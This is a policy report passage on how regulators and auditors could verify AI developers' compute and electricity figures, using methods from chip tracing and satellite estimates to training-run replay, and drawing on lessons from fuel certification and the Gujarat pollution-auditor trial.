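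The United States may soon have official figures for individual data centres. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more to replace estimates with data from each facility. About 1,400 respondents would have to file, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), and comments are open until 26 January 2027.

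Even a perfect meter at the gate would measure only a site's total electricity use, which still has to be divided among the site's users. Epoch lists three companies that use Colossus 2: SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes programming tools. Calculating how much electricity went into any one company's model requires the chip-hours of every job.

Data-centre operators express cooling overhead as *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while an Uptime Institute survey cited by Epoch AI found an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 megawatts. If the IT equipment used 40 GWh during a training run, the total would be 43.6 GWh at Google's ratio and 57.6 GWh at the survey average. An auditor can calculate the ratio from a meter at the site's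 boundary and another at the servers, but the operator owns the server meter.

An outsider who knows where a site is can easily establish which regional grid it is on, and this affects its emissions considerably. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimated the emissions of 403 large American sites. They found that the sites' electricity was 52% more carbon-intensive than the national average of 369 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. If that is right, a report that used the national average for these sites would understate their emissions by about a third.

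But estimates for whole fleets of data centres are unstable. This version of the study put the sites' emissions at more than 52 million tons. *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin* (Shah, 2026) covers the published version, which puts them at about 26 million. A developer would have had good reason to object if someone had used the higher figure to accuse it of understating its emissions.

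### Counting the chips

Invoices and shipping papers record every advanced AI chip's route from the factory to a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose using these papers to trace a random sample of chips. They compare this to the chain-of-custody tracing used for sustainable commodities and cite one of ISCC's certificates. Their comparison is close to the one with aviation fuel, but it concerns where the chips are, not how much computing they did.

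Chips are easiest to trace at their first sale. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that use them and others to server builders and a few large distributors, but further down the chain there are many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness when used alone. Their ratings are their own judgement, since nobody has tested the methods against one another.

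They give on-site inspection their highest rating for effectiveness, and such inspections already happen. An inspector picks a random sample of chips, reads the serial numbers and compares them with the inventory and with the numbers the company reported. This comparison needs a reliable list. The United States requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from one class of approved foreign data centres, but it has no central register of chips. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that included misleading inspectors.

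Two newer ideas reduce the need to travel. In the first, a regulator asks the owner to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. The disruption would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

In the second, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay shows the farthest the chip could be from the server. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They believe all the methods they propose could be ready in about a year.

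These methods were designed for export controls, which depend on whether a chip is in a permitted country. A compute report must also cover how long each chip ran and what it was used for.

### Estimates from satellite images and permits

Outside estimates need no cooperation from the company. Epoch finds data centres through news, permits and satellite images, then looks for cooling units, which on most modern AI sites stand outdoors. It estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans and calculates

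IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead here accounts for heat from other equipment. If Epoch doesn't know the number of chips, it divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, Epoch AI gives 139 megawatts, or 1,390 watts per chip, twice the chip's own rating. At that rate, the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B come to about 43 GWh before cooling, instead of the 21.6 GWh for the chips alone. (That is probably too high, since equipment doesn't run at peak power all the time.)

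Counting cooling equipment sometimes gives a very accurate estimate of a data center's capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six sources gave figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

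In theory, the cooling estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with other figures, they were between 77% and 118% of those figures, but Epoch also adjusted the model to fit them. It expects any estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. An estimate of 100,000 chips therefore means roughly 71,000 to 140,000, with a one-in-five chance that the true number is outside that range.

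Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch at first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

An error of 40% would be serious in a compute report, but the larger problem is that satellite images show a site's capacity, not how much of it is used. Epoch estimates that the chips at Colossus 2 were equivalent to 1.1 million H100s in June 2026. At 40% utilisation, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over six hours and California's threshold of 10^26 in under three days. Knowing that a developer has such a site therefore gives an outsider almost no evidence of whether a particular model exceeded either threshold. Satellite estimates are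 more useful for exposing exaggerated claims to investors than for detecting a training run whose compute the developer understated.

Forecasts based on contracts are even less precise. Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, based on the company's announced compute deals. Campaigners can use this estimate to ask for better disclosure, but it doesn't let an auditor check a past year's figure.

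### Cloud companies' logs and bills

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company that owns them has records of the rental. Avellar and Grunewald propose *compute provisioning audits* based on these records. The cloud company would gather its bills and its logs of which chips it assigned to each customer, then convert the chip hours into operations with the European Commission's formula for chips. It would compare the total with the hours it billed and report twice a year to the government or an accredited auditor.

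Cloud companies already have the logs and bills to audit, but nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as medium. If a cloud company can't measure utilisation, it has to assume a value or infer one from power use, so the FLOP total is much less certain than the hours. A customer may also rent from several cloud companies, so the companies would need a way to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

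Rented capacity is easiest to check when one customer rents a whole site. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, so an auditor could compare SpaceX's record of that site with Anthropic's. Colossus 2 has three users, so an auditor would also need to know how its capacity is divided among them. Epoch notes that the public often can't learn how much of a site an AI company rents.

Developers that own their data centres have no such second set of books.

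### Repeating part of a training run

Auditors of rented chips can confirm the number of hours but not what the chips computed. To check that, a verifier would have to examine the computation itself. Training the model again and comparing the results would not work, because training usually starts from random numbers. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs of the same procedure from different starting points end with different, equally valid parameters. Retraining Llama would also take another 30.84 million chip-hours.

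Researchers avoid both problems by repeating small parts of the run from a known starting point. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to saved copies of the model's state at regular intervals. A verifier takes one saved state, repeats the declared steps up to the next one, and checks that the results agree. If a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves the state every 500, there are 200 intervals, and repeating four of them takes 2% of the original work.

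Training software commonly keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, so a saved state holds three numbers per parameter. At four bytes each, one saved state of a model with 405 billion parameters takes almost 5 terabytes, and 200 take nearly a petabyte.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of this storage with short fingerprints. At every step, their software records a fingerprint of the model before and after the update, and another of the data it used. Each record is tied to the previous one, so later changes would show. The system repeats a random sample of steps to confirm that the declared procedure produces the recorded result. If it repeats each step with probability p, and k steps are false, then

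chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each false step has a 1% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is about 10% for 10 false steps and over 99% for 500. Large-scale cheating is therefore much easier to find than a few isolated cases, as it is when fuel auditors check a sample of farms.

Liu and Sharma tested their system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times larger than that model. If the overhead stayed at 19%, training Llama would take an extra 5.9 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $12 million at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed.

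A system designed to prove which data a model learned from could also support a compute figure. A complete chain of training steps shows how much data went through the model, and an outsider can use that amount and the number of parameters to calculate the number of operations. The system would not cover discarded runs or computation used to generate synthetic data, some of which the Commission's rules count.

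A simpler proposal, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), has developers sign a record of each training run and bind it to the finished model. The record includes the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum that would reveal later changes to the logs. The signature shows that nobody altered the record after signing, but not that it was accurate to begin with. The listed contents also omit the number of chips, which is needed to calculate chip-hours.

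### Sensors and reporting built into hardware

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on the developer's software can measure the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of devices that sit outside the chip. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, so a verifier can compare the traffic with the declared job. Analog sensors include the power meters that compute accounting would use. Operators could add both to existing data centres.

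Neither taps nor sensors are ready for this purpose. Baker and colleagues report that taps still face technical, logistical and security problems, and that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Sensors also have unsolved technical problems, and probably need a separate, trusted group of computers on which the verifier can repeat parts of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that rival governments both trust "a tall order". A regulator supervising a company in its own country should find this easier, since it could set up such a facility in the company's building.

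*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious proposal of enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These second processors would sign their observations and combine them across thousands of chips into a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP".

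The equipment in this design doesn't exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure or to support only simpler rules. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. Simpler security features, such as checking a chip's software when it starts, are already common, though companies adopted them for cybersecurity. Using them to report on workloads would take further research, and owners might have to replace less secure chips.

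### The origin of oil and the purpose of computing

The hardest thing to verify about a waste-based fuel is where its oil came from. The closest equivalent in a compute report is the purpose of each job. An electricity bill doesn't show whether a million chip-hours went into training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Unlike the frying that produces used cooking oil, a training step can be repeated to see whether the result matches, if the developer kept the starting state, the data and the code. In principle, a verifier could therefore check what a job was for, although researchers have so far shown this only for small models. A regulator that wants to use these methods in 2028 would have to require developers, before training starts, to keep these records.

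It is also hard to check whether the developer declared all its chips. This problem hardly arises for fuel, because a seller wants every tonne counted. Repeating the declared jobs can't show whether the developer left any chips out. Epoch's catalogue can't either, because it is incomplete. In early December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the missing capacity isn't secret, since Epoch generally leaves out older sites and has incomplete coverage of small ones.

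Avellar and Grunewald recount that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it concentrated on inspecting known facilities. It later began to draw on a much broader range of information about each country.

Staff are one source for checking AI developers' reports. Building and running a large data centre takes many people, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, with precedents in other fields. Whistleblower programmes could also start without new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Still, protecting staff who report undeclared computing is one of the few measures available to a regulator in 2026.

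### Trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object to handing over the evidence these checks need. A saved state from late in training is nearly the finished model, which may have been very expensive to train. The list of training runs shows what a company tried and which ideas failed, and rental contracts show the prices it paid.

The totals are less sensitive than the records behind them. Meta and DeepSeek voluntarily published their chip-hours, model sizes and token counts. Other developers may not want competitors to know how efficiently they train, but this concern is weaker if they show the figures only to an authority that must keep them confidential.

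On-site inspection is the simplest way to check confidential records. The auditor reads them at the developer's site, without removing them, and reports only whether the total is right. Fuel certification schemes protect producers' emissions calculations in a similar way. Inspection can start now, but the auditor still learns the developer's secrets, and someone who audits several developers might carry ideas from one to another.

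*Confidential computing* would reduce how much any person has to see. The chip encrypts a program and its data while the program runs, and confirms which program ran. Both sides could approve a program that reads the training records and outputs only a result. Nvidia's chips already support confidential computing, but in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that the feature didn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, such as nearly all large training runs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would remove this limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. An ordinary company is a weaker opponent, so a domestic regulator could perhaps accept a lower standard.

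Liu and Sharma offer another compromise that lets a verifier check the chain of fingerprints without learning the training method. Cryptographic proofs can go further by showing that each step was correct without revealing anything about it. Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many.

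None of these techniques corrects a false log. A confidential program that adds up chip-hours uses whatever figures the developer supplies, so someone still has to check those figures against other evidence, such as the cloud company's bill or an inspector's count of the chips.

How much a developer has to reveal also depends on the rule. A developer can show that a model used less than 10^25 FLOP with a verified statement to that effect, and keep the exact figure secret. An energy report requires an actual number, and so does the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

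## Who should audit developers, and how can auditors be kept independent?

When an auditor reads confidential records and publishes only a result, outsiders have to trust the auditor. In fuel certification, the company under audit chooses and pays the audit firm. A refinery that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a different auditor when its yearly certificate runs out, or move to a certification scheme with easier rules.

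Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An auditor who fails a client keeps this year's fee but may lose next year's, while one with a reputation for leniency may attract new clients. Audited companies also hire their auditors directly in financial accounting, credit ratings, food safety and carbon offsets, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They knew of no market that worked differently, so they helped to create one.

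### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. A court introduced the audits because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

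Before the trial, everyone involved told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that kept the old system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other half went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

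- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

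Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. The comparison shows how often auditors gave false passes:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust: colleges' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

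"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors apparently chose numbers that passed without looking suspiciously good. The new rules reduced this practice but didn't stop it.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so better incentives made a difference even within the same firm.

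Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom closed plants slightly over the limit but often acted against those at more than ten times the limit. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

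Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. A simplified inequality shows how the parts could reinforce one another. An auditor who thinks only about money reports honestly if

p × L > B

where p is the chance that someone repeats the measurement, L is what the auditor loses if caught, and B is what the auditor gains from a false pass. Random assignment and central payment lower B, because the plant can no longer reward the auditor with more work. Repeat measurements raise p, and a well-paid job that the auditor could lose raises L. With p at 20%, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. Without repeat measurements p is close to zero, so higher fees alone would achieve little.

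### How fuel and AI differ from Gujarat

A second team can repeat a measurement of a factory's smoke two weeks after an audit, because the emissions will be much the same. At a fuel depot, the oil has usually left by the time a second auditor arrives, so they can only check the books the first auditor read. A second audit could still expose an auditor who skipped part of the work, but it would be less useful if a collector had deceived an honest auditor with false papers, because the same papers could also deceive the second.

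Compute reports are somewhat better suited to repeat checks. A second auditor can go through the same job logs and electricity bills a year later, and rerun part of the training if the developer kept the necessary records.

Gujarat also had a single regulator with authority over every plant and auditor in the trial, whereas a fuel supply chain can cross several countries. A certification scheme could assign auditors to its members worldwide, but if it did so alone, companies that preferred to choose their own might join another scheme. The EU or ICAO would have to require every scheme they recognise to assign auditors.

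The regulator was also willing to punish polluters. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. More honest reports may not change companies' behaviour if those that fail face no penalty.

An auditor would probably need much longer to learn how a large AI developer schedules and records its computing than to learn how to sample wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where getting to know a client is costly. They also warn that their results cover only two years, and that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

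### Accreditation and rotation in the fuel sector

EU fuel regulators are changing who may audit and for how long, but companies will still choose and pay their auditors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/196* (2025) requires audit firms to be accredited by a national accreditation body under the ISO standard already named in ISCC's rules. The accreditation must cover the particular scheme whose certificates the firm issues. A firm that also verifies claims must meet two further standards, one of them for checking greenhouse gas statements.

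This requirement dates from 2022, but the Commission has postponed it twice because national bodies needed more time to prepare. Firms that already audit for a recognised scheme may continue without this accreditation until 31 December 2026. The Commission had until the end of 2025 to assess whether each existing scheme's rules were clear enough for an accreditation body to test auditors against them.

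From 2028, Germany will require audit firms to be accredited by the German accreditation body, DAkkS, according to Biofuels International. If this also applies to foreign firms, an auditor in Latvia could no longer rely on Latvian approval alone when auditing fuel sold in Germany.

The draft revision of the EU's certification rules goes further for waste and residues, and would require a company to change its audit firm every three years. Neste calls this disproportionate. It says a new firm has to learn the business from the beginning, companies typically spend around three months preparing for an audit, and qualified auditors are already scarce. It would rather have the same firm send a different auditor.

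Rotating individual auditors within the same firm would prevent an auditor from becoming too friendly with the client's staff. But the firm would still want to keep the client, and could pressure the next auditor it sends. Rotating firms would limit how much future income one client can offer, though the client could still choose another lenient firm.

Gujarat already had versions of accreditation and rotation. Its regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, team members needed relevant degrees, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still gave false passes for 29% of readings. This is a reason not to expect much from either reform, though the comparison isn't exact because the regulator hardly reviewed the reports it received. An accreditation body that watched audits and withdrew approvals could do better. Accreditation should also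 help with mistakes caused by poor training, which are a separate problem from auditors wanting to please a client.

### Who checks developers today

In the EU, a public authority can check developers itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. To check compute and energy, though, the Office would need job logs and electricity bills, and it would have to get them through an information request.

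The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also requires outside evaluations of the most advanced models, if the developer can find qualified evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect this to make testing more consistent across the industry, though they note that Meta and the Chinese developers have not signed. These evaluations cover a model's risks, so a developer can pass one without anyone examining its chip-hours.

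Elsewhere, outside checks depended mostly on developers' goodwill at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, worked under confidential contracts and mainly tested what models could do. An evaluator who wanted access to the next model had a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator.

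Few people are also available to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people in total. They add that these evaluators rarely verify specific claims, partly because developers' statements about safety are often too vague to test. But a compute claim such as "3.8 × 10^25 FLOP" is precise, so an auditor with the right records could decide whether it is correct.

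### What an audited emissions statement covers

Large companies already hire outside firms to check their greenhouse gas figures, and some are legally required to. California's SB 253, passed in 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their emissions. An outside firm must check the figures for direct emissions and emissions from purchased electricity, with limited assurance at first and reasonable assurance from 2030.

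For *limited assurance*, the outside firm mainly asks how the company produced its figures, compares them with earlier years and investigates anything unusual. It then states that it found nothing to suggest a material error. For *reasonable assurance*, which fuel auditors must already provide, the firm tests more of the underlying records, such as meter readings and bills, and states that the figures are correct in all material respects.

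Either kind covers the whole company's emissions. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 GWh of electricity a year and its auditor ignores errors below 5%. The total could then be wrong by up to 500 GWh without the auditor treating the error as material. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply about 21.6 GWh for training, so the auditor could overlook 23 such runs. An accurate company total also doesn't show how the electricity was divided among models. If the developer rents its chips, much of the electricity may appear in the cloud company's statement instead.

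These audits are still a useful starting point because they give an outside firm a reason to learn where a company's meters are and how it collects its bills. A regulator could ask the same firm to check one more table, listing the electricity and chip-hours for each large training run.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

The most detailed plan for auditing developers comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of advanced AI effective and universal. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, each of which rests on more evidence than the one below:

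| Level | Length | Evidence about compute | Rough cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The developer's own statements | $300,000–600,000 | Available now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Records of how compute was allocated, samples of training logs | $1 million or more | 2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full compute accounting | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
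| 4, very high | Continuous | Tests of the hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

Brundage and colleagues treat unexplained compute as a warning sign, because a developer that can't account for its chips may not fully understand its own activities or may be hiding something. But under their plan, an auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size only at level 3 or higher. At lower levels, auditors will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, because compute accounting is so difficult. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every developer followed that advice, outsiders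 wouldn't know whether the reported compute was complete.

Level 2 could still support a narrower check. An auditor who sees the allocation records and some training logs can test whether the hours assigned to a model match its reported compute. A mismatch might reveal that the developer had moved hours to another ledger entry.

The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harm to users such as emotional dependence. They do not cover energy or wider effects on society, including greater vulnerability to power cuts. An energy auditor would need a separate mandate to check electricity use, but could use the same chip-hour records.

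Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about who should pay. They say letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and large customers as possible payers, but recommend none of them because the evidence is thin. From level 3 of their plan, someone other than the developer would have to pay. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. They say an auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions if a developer refuses access without a good reason.

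Some of the contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. That gives them an interest in the growth of auditing, though the stricter rules on payment and independence would also restrict their employers' business.

### Licensed, registered and public auditors

American legislators disagree about whether AI auditors should need a licence. The draft Great American AI Act would have the director of a federal AI centre license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The draft appears to have become the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives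 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026.

Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

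According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, so they could certify themselves. Hashim also says the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In Gujarat, the same kind of competition led auditors to charge less than a proper audit cost. Even the fuel system is stricter than the bill on paper, because its auditors have to follow a recognised scheme's rules.

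The time it takes to license auditors is a practical reason for a temporary exemption, but not for a law that prevents the Department from setting standards later. The EU adopted its accreditation rule for fuel auditors in 2022 and won't apply it until 2027, although fuel auditing was already an established business. Waiting that long for licensed AI auditors would leave developers unchecked for years.

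Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough", and its head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. He also said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

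A proposal in the Massachusetts senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. More frequent audits would leave less time for a problem to go unnoticed, but they would also make each developer a more valuable client. If the fee per audit stayed the same, an evaluator who lost a client would lose three payments a year, compared with one under annual audits.

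The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the government examine developers itself from the start. Under this proposal, government-accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. A public examiner doesn't depend on the developer for income, which removes the main conflict of interest in private auditing. But Gujarat turned to private auditors because its public inspections seemed to have failed. Public examiners can also come under political pressure. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its bill partly to protect itself from an executive branch that had targeted it.

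All four proposals are about catastrophic risk or safety practices, and none seems to include checking compute or energy figures. This is odd because compute often determines which developers need an audit. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent tests for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as Quartz (2026) reported. Such a threshold has little effect unless someone checks how much compute developers used.

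The two federal bills could even make checking harder. According to Hashim, both would override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. New York might then lose its chance to demand compute figures through the RAISE Act's rule-making power.

### A small market with very large clients

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. If all its clients pay the same amount, an audit firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many leading developers, and several audit firms would have to share them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that firms could take on other work.

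Splitting the audit between electricity and compute would help. Firms that verify greenhouse gas statements could check electricity, since they already compare meter readings with bills for many industries. That range of clients would also make them less dependent on any one AI developer. Checking compute requires specialists who understand training logs, but they could work under a larger firm that takes responsibility for the whole report. Many of these specialists own shares in AI companies, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

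A regulator could also copy the payment system from Gujarat. Suppose ten developers pay into a fund, and the regulator assigns each of them an auditor for three years and pays the auditors from the fund. At $1 million per audit, plus 20% for repeat checks, each developer would pay $1.2 million a year. The chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, so a year's payment would be about 2% of the cost of that training run.

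With so few developers, the repeat checks would have to work differently. If a second team repeated two of the ten audits each year, a developer that filed a false report every year would have about a 51% chance of avoiding a repeat check for three years. The second team could instead check a random 20% of the days in every developer's records. If a developer had falsified its records for ten separate days, there would be only an 11% chance that none of those days would be checked.
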